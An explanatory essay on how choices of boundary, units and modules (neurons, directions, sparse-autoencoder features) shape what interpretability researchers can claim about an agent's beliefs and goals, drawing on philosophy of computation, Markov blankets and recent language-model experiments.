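# How the choice of modules shapes what we read inside an agent

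## Modules, labels and what it takes to know an agent's internals

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Animals, chess programs and AI models that book flights are all agents. People usually explain an agent's behaviour in terms of its parts, with one part holding beliefs, another holding goals, and a third using both to choose an action. To explain a particular system this way, someone first has to choose the smallest pieces to work with, called units, and group them into modules that each do one job. They then give each module a label, such as "belief", "preference" or "plan", that describes what it does or represents. A division is one complete way of splitting a system into modules. The same system often allows several divisions, and a label that fits a module well in one division may not fit any module in another.

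Philosophers of computation have argued for decades over what makes it true that a physical object computes one thing rather than another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a much younger branch of AI research, try to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs. They face the same question whenever they name a part of a network.

### Three kinds of knowledge

In *Learning human preferences*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is a full map from inputs to outputs, enough to predict what the agent will do in any circumstances. White-box knowledge covers the algorithm, meaning the agent's internal modules and how they pass information to one another. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels for the modules, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

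In software, for comparison, someone who has only the compiled program can feed it inputs and note the outputs. If they also have the source code, but with every variable and function name replaced by a random string, they can follow each step but still need the original names to learn what the steps are for.

Complete access to one level of an agent gives complete knowledge of that level, but inferring the next level requires outside assumptions. For example, one program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop while another computes n(n + 1)/2. They agree on every input, so no test of outputs can tell them apart, although they use very different algorithms. Armstrong's examples are a model with idle machinery added and, from physics, matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, two very different formulations of quantum theory that turned out to be equivalent. Similarly, the algorithm does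 not determine the labels. Armstrong points out that if we erase the labels on the diagram, we can write "beliefs" where "preferences" stood and keep every arrow.

A commenter on Armstrong's post raised the further possibility that preferences are a quantity an observer computes from many of the robot's parameters, using a function that appears nowhere in its code, rather than a part of the robot. Nothing rules this out in advance. If so, the word "preference" describes the robot as a whole, and a search for the preference module will fail however good the tools are.

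Armstrong's diagrams also come with the boxes already drawn. Neural networks do not.

### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed rule, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. A layer's activations, listed in order, form its activation vector. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting millions or billions of them a little at a time until the network does well at its task. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the resulting strategies as "inscrutable" to the developers themselves.

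Engineers can read every weight in a neural network, record every activation, and silence or stimulate any neuron, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. But they still have no diagram of the network's modules and how they connect, and reading the neurons one at a time does not readily produce one. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a single neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and no sensible label covers all four.

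We can also divide a layer into parts other than its neurons. An activation vector is a point in a space, and we can describe it using any basis, meaning any set of axes that covers the space. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations 3 and 1. One person reports the activations themselves, (3, 1), and another reports their sum and difference, (4, 2). Neither report loses information, because anyone can work out either pair from the other. But the two people have divided the layer into different parts, and a concept might line up with the sum while lining up with neither neuron.

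*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model. If you multiply the embeddings by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, you get a model that behaves identically but has entirely different axes. In other layers the neurons' own axes are special, because the fixed rule acts on each neuron separately. This may encourage concepts to line up with neurons during training, though often they don't. How well neurons serve as pieces is an open question again. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in one type of layer give as sparse a set of parts as the learned dictionaries of directions that many researchers had been using instead.

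The number of candidate parts is enormous even if we consider only neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible sets of neurons. For a layer of 512 neurons, that number has 155 digits.

Recording activations shows which parts are active together with which inputs. To find out what a part does, researchers change it. An intervention sets some part of a system to a chosen value and lets everything downstream run as usual. Mueller and colleagues write its effect as

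IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here x is the input, z is the part being studied, z₁ is its value without intervention, z₂ is the value the experimenter sets it to, and m is a measurement of the output. IE stands for "indirect effect". If m is the probability the model gives to a particular word, and setting z to z₂ lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.2, the effect is 0.7.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reports that Anthropic's model Claude, given the phrase "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", first activated an internal representation of Texas and then used it to arrive at Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. So some part of the model carries the name of the state from one step to the next. The changed answer alone doesn't show whether the researchers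 drew the boundaries of that part correctly.

### Vehicles and contents

In the Dallas experiment, the researchers altered a pattern of activations that stood for Texas. Philosophers call the internal thing the vehicle and what it stands for the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. Sometimes it means a neuron or a direction in activation space, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

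Confusing the contents of a model's representations with their vehicles matters because the two call for different research. Researchers can study which contents a model represents, for instance whether it keeps track of facts about its user. They can also study whether single neurons or directions spread over many neurons carry those contents, and they may get this wrong even when they are right about the contents.

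The labels "belief" and "goal" also describe how the rest of the system uses a state. Williams and colleagues observe that believing the house is on fire and intending to set it on fire are very different states, although both concern the same proposition. Someone who has found the right vehicle and read its content correctly must still find out how it is used before calling it a belief.

### One gate, two functions

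A very small device shows how much depends on the grouping. The philosopher Oron Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes an electrical gate with two input channels and one output, an example he first published in 2001. The gate works like this:

- If both inputs are above 5 volts, it emits 5–10 volts.
- If both inputs are below 2.5 volts, it emits 0–2.5 volts.
- In every other case it emits 2.5–5 volts.

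To say what the gate computes, we have to turn voltages into digits. If voltages above 5 volts count as 1 and all others as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If the threshold is 2.5 volts instead, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output if 1 means above 5 V (AND) | Output if 1 means above 2.5 V (OR) |
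|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An input digit does not mean the same voltage in both output columns, so it helps to follow some actual voltages through the gate.

| Inputs | Output | Threshold at 5 V | Threshold at 2.5 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 V, 1 V | 0–2.5 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1 V, 4 V | 2.5–5 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 1 V, 7 V | 2.5–5 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
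| 4 V, 4 V | 2.5–5 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 4 V, 7 V | 2.5–5 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7 V, 7 V | 5–10 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Both readings are legitimate, since each holds for every possible input and groups neighbouring voltages together. This distinguishes the example from Hilary Putnam's argument that nearly every physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton. Putnam's argument depends on grouping unrelated states of the rock after the fact. Shagrir claims only that some systems implement more than one function.

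One of the three ways to sort the low, middle and high ranges into two groups gives no gate. If low and high count as one digit and middle as the other, two low inputs produce a low output but a low and a high input produce a middle one, so the same pair of digits leads to two different answers. One of Shagrir's companion examples in the same paper also fails. He describes another gate as XOR (1 when exactly one input is 1) with the threshold at 5 volts and as NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) with the threshold at 2.5 volts. But two inputs of 3 volts both count as 1 at the lower threshold, and by his description the gate then emits 2.5–5 volts, which is a 1 where NAND requires a 0. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, pairs XOR with OR instead, using slightly different voltages, and that pair works.

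The book then describes a small machine that sends two binary digits to an AND gate and an XOR gate in parallel. Together the gates add the digits. Given 1 and 1, for example, the AND gate outputs 1 and the XOR gate outputs 0, which makes 10, binary for two. If this adder is built from Shagrir's gates, then at a lower threshold the same hardware is a pair of OR gates, which do not add. If an engineer had labelled the module "adder", the label would be wrong at the lower threshold.

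Moving the threshold changes how voltages are grouped, but we can also keep the groups and change their labels. If we keep the threshold at 2.5 volts but read the upper range as "false" and the lower as "true", the OR gate becomes an AND gate. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that philosophers have conflated these two phenomena. They call the freedom in grouping physical states functional indeterminacy and the freedom in interpreting the groups interpretative indeterminacy. Slide rules make use of interpretative indeterminacy. The user adds two lengths by sliding them together, but reads the result as a product because the lengths are marked on a logarithmic scale.

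Philosophers dispute how much this matters. Shagrir grants that his gate has a richer description, as a gate with three values, from which both AND and OR follow. The philosopher Frances Egan makes a related point about another of his examples, in which the same gate drives a robot arm. In one set-up the arm moves if either of two sensors registers pressure, and in the other it moves only if both do. Shagrir argues in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation* that what the voltages represent decides whether the gate computes OR or AND. Egan replies in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that ordinary causal facts decide this, namely which voltages arrive and how the gate responds. Once these are specified, she writes, nothing about the computation remains indeterminate.

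Egan is right about the full table of voltages. But for a neural network, the counterpart of that table is the complete list of weights, which engineers already have but cannot interpret. Anyone who wants a shorter description has to leave out detail, and as the gate example shows, two people can do this without making a mistake and still arrive at different functions. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf argue in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* that, except in special circumstances, a system's physical dynamics do not determine which function it computes.

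### The choices an interpreter makes

To interpret an agent, an interpreter first has to decide where the agent stops and its surroundings begin. For the robot arm, that means deciding whether the sensors and the motor are part of the system. The interpreter then chooses units, which in a network may be neurons, directions in activation space or features that a second network has learned to pick out, and groups them into modules. The interpreter can test this division by changing a module and checking whether the effect matches what a simpler causal model predicts. Researchers call this correspondence causal abstraction. Several divisions may pass the test, and the interpreter still has to decide which of them to use and which modules, if any, deserve labels such as "belief" and "preference".

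## Where to draw the line around the agent

Where we draw the boundary can determine whether we find an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They argue that measuring it requires first adopting a reference frame, which is a set of commitments about what counts as what. The account of agency they use has four conditions: an agent is an individual with a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has goals or norms, and it adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of those goals.

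### Four properties and the commitments behind them

To treat something as an individual, an observer has to choose its boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, we might count the stick as part of them or as part of their surroundings. They also describe a program that learns by trial and error and uses a neural network to process the images it observes. The boundary could enclose the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. In the second case, the early layers belong to the environment, and the agent observes their output instead of the raw image. Moving the boundary can even change the agent's optimal policy, which is the best rule for turning observations into actions.

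To call something the source of an action is to make a claim about causes. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does something, in a sense, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement. To express this difference in a causal model, we have to choose which variables to include, and with some choices the model no longer contains an agent.

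Goals are harder still, because any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, whose goal we could describe as keeping the room at 20°. A reward function that gives zero for every outcome fits every behaviour, since no behaviour could score higher. An observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.

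Whether an agent adapts depends on which changes in behaviour the observer decides to count. A fixed policy, which always gives the same output for the same input, adapts if any difference in output counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts.

These four arguments are not equally strong. Someone could accept everything about the stick and reply that a person and a person with a stick are two different systems, each with its own definite degree of agency. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and also rely on the other properties. In the thermostat example, the boundary stays the same but the verdict about agency still changes. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

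### Markov blankets

Some researchers have tried to identify the agent's boundary from the system's own statistics, using a construct called a Markov blanket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for inference. They later became central to the free-energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston that describes organisms as if they were inferring the state of their surroundings.

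Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, take a system x over some period of time and split it into three parts, x = (η, b, μ). Here η is external, b is the boundary and μ is internal. The boundary is a Markov blanket if

P(η, μ | b) = P(η | b) P(μ | b).

Once we know what happened at the boundary, learning about the outside doesn't help us infer anything more about the inside. Suppose a weather station has a counter that goes up each time its rain gauge tips. Knowing that it rained helps us guess the counter's value, but not if we already have the gauge's full record. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa also divide the boundary into a sensory part, which influences the inside but is not directly influenced by it, and an active part, which influences the outside but is not directly influenced by it.

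The condition is exact, but it applies to variables someone has already listed. For example, a lamp might come on if anyone presses a button outside a room or a button inside it. If the lamp is our only boundary variable, it is not a blanket, because when the lamp is on, learning that nobody pressed the outside button tells us that somebody pressed the inside one. If we instead describe the same device by the signal on each of the two wires leading to the lamp, the wires do form a blanket.

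One list of variables can also contain several blankets. In a chain of five variables where each influences only the next, the second, third and fourth variables each separate what comes before from what comes after. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa describe particles nested inside particles, with an inner blanket around the part of a system that keeps track of the system's own beliefs. The mathematics does not determine which of these blankets is the edge of the agent. Tools raise the same difficulty as Bohr's stick, and *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) asks where the boundary lies when a skilled craftsman uses specialised tools.

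Philosophers have questioned whether a blanket is a boundary in the world. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for analysing a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the real boundaries of things. They argue that only Friston blankets could settle disputes about where a mind ends, and that these require strong theoretical assumptions. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two are the same construct in different mathematical settings, one static and one changing over time. Even if that is right, the choice of variables still matters, as the lamp example shows. One of the assumptions behind Friston blankets is also disputed. The free-energy literature often infers a blanket from the absence of direct connections between inside and outside, but *Knitting a Markov blanket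 is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) challenges that inference.

More recent work searches for blankets in data, but it still assumes that the system splits into external, boundary and internal variables. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) treats two objects as equivalent if we could swap their insides without changing the statistics of the boundary. By that standard, two agents that behave the same but have quite different beliefs and goals would be the same kind of object. We might use a blanket to decide where to look for modules, but we will still have to identify them some other way.

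### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the flow perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

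0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The two probabilities swap, and the mouse starts choosing left. Its choice responds to a change in its consequences, which marks it as a decision.

A second test separates goals from means. The experimenter arranges things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that works out which variables are decisions, which are goals and which belong to the same agent. They prove that the algorithm is correct under five assumptions, including that every agent acts optimally.

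The proof takes the list of variables as given. Kenton and colleagues show what happens when the list changes, using the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer that should give correct readings.

| Variables in the model | What the algorithm calls a decision | What it calls a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
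| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three models are accurate. The second leaves out the blueprint, so the decision is located at the thermometer instead. In the third, which leaves out correctness, the thermometer itself is the goal.

The number of agents can also change. In a common design for learning systems, a component called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another called the actor uses those predictions to pick an action. In a detailed model, the algorithm identifies these components as two agents. The actor's goal is a high score from the critic, and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction. In a coarser model of the same system, there is one agent, whose goal is reward. Both accounts are correct, because the first describes the goals of the parts and the second describes the goal of the whole system.

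The boundary can also extend back in time to include the process that produced a system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working as before, so it fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts.

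Language models make this verdict less clear. Suppose we tell a model in its instructions that the command for saving a file now deletes it, and the model uses a different command without any change to its weights. We could say that it adapted to a change in what its actions do, or that a fixed policy received a new input. Abel and colleagues describe this choice in their discussion of adaptation. The answer depends on whether we put the instructions inside or outside the agent.

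### Four boundaries for a language-model agent

A language model that books flights for a customer might have a prompt describing its role, access to a booking site, and a file of notes from earlier sessions. We could identify the agent with the model's weights, one running conversation, the character the model plays, or the whole system, including its tools and notes.

**The weights** are the same in every conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we are not talking to the abstract model or to the hardware. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026) in *Where is the Mind?*, he rejects the model because it does not change during a conversation and behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it. He rejects the hardware because successive steps of one conversation may run in different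 data centres, while a single chip works on many conversations at once.

**One running conversation** is the first candidate Beckmann and Butlin defend. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that only a transcript and similar weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) and uses them when producing later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles a plan. For example, when Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was already active before it began the line.

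They also tested whether the stored results matter apart from the text. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into presenting itself as conscious, and edited the stored results for its past replies without changing the text. Asked "who are you?" ten times in each condition, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a "language model" with it. This is a small experiment on one model, but it shows that the stored results, and not only the transcript, shape what comes next.

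Still, the same model can rebuild its stored results almost exactly from the transcript, so they add little information beyond the transcript and weights. But when a service switches models partway through a conversation, the new model has to process the transcript afresh and may plan a different rhyme. Chalmers counts the conversation as one continuing entity, connected by its memory thread, while Beckmann and Butlin would say that one mind has replaced another.

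**The character** can change while the model stays the same. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had the open model Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, and found a direction in its activations that predicts its choices. Along this direction, 500 harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless versions on the same topics when the model played its default assistant, but 1.15 points higher when a prompt gave it an evil character. When the researchers added the direction to one task in a pair and subtracted it from the other, the model's chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the change.

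The researchers found no clear sign of a preference that stays the same whichever character is active. So someone who labels this direction "the model's preferences" has found the right direction but is wrong about whose preferences it represents. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates for the agent. One is a character within a single conversation. The other is the machinery in a model that produces a given character wherever it appears, which would make every conversation with that character part of one mind. That mind would have no memory shared between conversations, and it could believe one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another.

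Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, draw a wider boundary. They compare a chat to Dungeons and Dragons, where two players bring characters to life by responding to each other. They argue that the user and the model jointly simulate the chat's character, each predicting what the other will do. On their view, the character's mind spans the user's brain and whatever models take part, so it can survive a switch from one model to another. If they are right, even a perfect map of the network would leave out part of the character.

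**The whole system** is the usual meaning of "agent" in software. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes such an agent as a language model with a prompt that specifies what the agent is, a growing record of its earlier outputs, sometimes an external database of memories, and a software environment where its text has effects. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that without memory or tools, it is unclear how to distinguish the agent from the model, the user's prompts, or the environment that the text describes.

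The boundary we choose determines the answer to two ordinary questions about the flight-booking agent.

| Boundary | What does it want? | Where is its memory? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No single answer, since preferences vary with the character | In the weights, fixed when training ended |
| One running conversation | Whatever currently guides its replies, which may change partway through | Also in the transcript and the stored results computed from it |
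| The character | What that character prefers, such as harmless tasks for the default assistant | In the conversation, and partly in the user's mind if Keeling and Street are right |
| The model with its tools and notes | Also the goals written into its prompt and notes, such as finding a cheap flight | Also in files that outlast the conversation |

Suppose the notes file records that the customer hates early flights, and someone changes "early" to "late". If we count the file as part of the agent, the edit tampers with the agent's memory; otherwise it deceives the agent, as a forged letter would. A researcher who looks for this belief only in the network's activations won't find it until the model reads the file.

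### Does a choice of frame make agency arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues call the commitments in a reference frame arbitrary, and many readers will think this goes too far. Agency might be relative to a frame in the same harmless way that speed is. The speed of a train is a fact once we specify that it is relative to the ground.

Some of the evidence supports this view. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, evolved simulated creatures that had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. The researchers settled the boundary in advance by giving each creature up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. They could then calculate how much of each movement's direct cause lay in the hidden nodes and how much in the sensors. The hidden nodes' share was significantly larger in creatures that had evolved with one sensor instead of two. This fits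 the idea that a creature that senses less at any moment must rely more on memory. The result depends on the boundary, but the choice of boundary alone could not have produced it.

Frames can also differ in how useful they are. Keeling and Street appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, one that counts as real because describing it makes prediction much easier. In the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules turn squares on a grid on and off, a "glider" is a shape that travels across the grid. We could predict every square without mentioning gliders, but it would take far more work. If treating a character as an agent saves as much work, that choice of frame isn't arbitrary. Researchers have proposed ways to measure this saving.

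The best reply to the comparison with speed is that Abel and colleagues have no rule for converting agency from one frame to another. Physicists have such a rule for speed, so observers who use different frames can check each other's results. Abel and colleagues also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Predictive success alone can't settle the choice, because it depends on what we want to predict. The customer cares about what will happen next in this conversation, and the character may be the best guide to that. A company deciding whether to release the model needs to know about every character that a prompt could bring out, so the weights are the more useful boundary for that decision.

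Gilg and colleagues' experiments suggest that partial conversion rules may exist. The evil character's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's, at −0.15. But they also trained a probe only on the assistant and applied it to the network's activations while the network played the evil character. The probe's predictions correlated with that character's preferences at +0.24. This correlation is weak, but it means that something the probe learned inside one boundary carried over to another.

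## Choosing the smallest units: neurons, directions or learned features

If we draw the agent's boundary around a single language model and leave out its tools and notes, we still have to decide which pieces of its activity to read. The three main candidates are neurons, directions and learned features. They differ in how researchers obtain them and in what researchers must assume to use them.

| Unit | How researchers obtain it | What it assumes |
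|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The network already has it | Concepts line up with the network's own axes |
| Direction for a chosen concept | They compare activations on examples with and without the concept | The concept varies along a straight line |
| Learned feature | They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations | Each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list |

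These are all units for reading activations. Some researchers divide up the weights instead, as Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) do for single neurons in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*.

### Neurons

A language model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer in turn reads that vector and adds to it. Most of the neurons that researchers debate are in blocks called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes what such a neuron adds as its activation multiplied by a fixed vector. If the fixed vector is (2, −1), an activation of 3 adds (6, −3) and an activation of −1 adds (−2, 1). Because positive and negative activations have opposite effects, some researchers treat each neuron as two units, called poles.

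We can label a neuron by the inputs that activate it or by the vector it adds, and the two labels may differ.

Neurons are already part of the network's computation, so an analysis can start without training anything else. But some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) cites this neuron in arguing that neurons are not natural units for human understanding.

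Early results from language models looked worse. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project he had started at OpenAI found in 2023 that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

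### Directions for a chosen concept

A concept that matches no neuron may still match some other axis. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the simplest way to find one, using an imaginary network with three neurons. A researcher has the network process cats in many contexts and averages the activations. The result, (0.8, 0, 0.35), is the "cat" direction. To score a new activation vector, we multiply its entries by the matching entries of the cat direction and add up the results. For example, (1, 5, 0) scores 1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 + 0 × 0.35 = 0.8. The second neuron's activity doesn't affect the score. Researchers often also subtract the average for other texts, or train a classifier on labelled examples, so that the direction reflects what is distinctive about cats.

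Directions can have large effects on behaviour, as the preference direction in Gilg and colleagues' experiments did.

Some concepts can't be represented by a single direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work on the older language model GPT-2, in which the model's representations of the days of the week form a circle. To capture a circle, a researcher may need two directions or a non-linear map.

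A more serious problem in looking for an agent's beliefs and goals is that we have to choose the concept before we start. If we collect texts that we think involve a goal and texts that we think don't, we can nearly always find a direction that separates them to some degree, whether or not the network uses it for anything. We also learn nothing about concepts we didn't think to look for.

### Superposition

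Elhage and colleagues proposed that concepts might not line up with neurons because of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that hold five concepts. The five concepts can be directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart.

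| Concept | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 is polysemantic. It responds to all five concepts, so it is hard to interpret on its own. But we can recover the concepts by scoring the activations along each of the five directions. When only B is present, B scores 1, its neighbours A and C score 0.31, and D and E score −0.81. If we ignore every score below 0.5, only B remains.

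Now suppose A and C are present together. Their vectors add up to (0.19, 0.59), which points exactly in B's direction. B scores 0.62 while A and C score only 0.19 each, so we would conclude that B is present and that A and C are not. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Real networks have more room, because a space with thousands of dimensions contains an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions, which barely interfere with each other.

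### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does store its concepts in overlapping directions, we would like to find all of them at once, without choosing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to do this. It takes an activation vector x, computes a list of feature activations f(x), and uses the list to build an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

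f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training sets the two matrices W and the two vectors b. The function σ turns negative numbers, and in some designs small positive ones, into zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the matching entry of f(x) determines how much of that direction to add. For the five concepts above, an ideal SAE's W_dec would have five columns, and the SAE would represent B alone as f = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

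Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)) + αL_aux.

The first term is the reconstruction error. S is a penalty for using many features at once, often the sum of their activations, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some designs need the last term, for example to revive features that have stopped activating. Other designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest activations. Without some pressure towards sparsity, the problem would have no unique solution, since a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can usually produce the same vector in infinitely many ways.

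Some of the best evidence for SAEs comes from InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron. Researchers had already found curve-detecting neurons in its early layers, but the set had gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found more curve detectors that filled gaps, and also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. The new curve detectors are hard to explain as wishful labelling, because the neighbouring detectors already indicated what was missing. In language models, Anthropic first applied SAEs to a layer of 512 neurons and later to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model.

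SAEs have weaknesses too. The approximation x̂ is never perfect, so it leaves out some of the network's activity. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can do well on common summary scores, so a good score doesn't prove that the features reflect something the network learned. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model with SAEs reported different results.

### Feature splitting

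The researcher chooses the number of features in the dictionary, and that choice affects which features appear. Leask and colleagues recount an example from Anthropic's 2023 work in which a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, that feature split into three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting, and nothing in the loss function determines when it should stop.

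Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would recover the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity in separate experiments.

A test of completeness called stitching moves features between sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries of different sizes. The experiment used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two trained on the newer model Gemma 2 2B. It compared each feature in a larger dictionary with its closest match in a smaller one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, a feature counted as new if its best match scored below 0.7.

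Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. Adding these new features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions. Adding features that did have a close match tended to make them worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice, so Leask and colleagues replaced the old features with them instead. One new feature responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.589 higher than usual, against 0.293 for the larger SAE, so the smaller dictionary had missed something rather than just describing it more coarsely. By adding and swapping features, the researchers moved in steps from 768 features to 12,288, and reconstruction improved on average throughout.

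Researchers tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a first. The second SAE learned a smaller dictionary of 2,304 directions and used four of them, on average, to represent each original feature. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature out of five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing.

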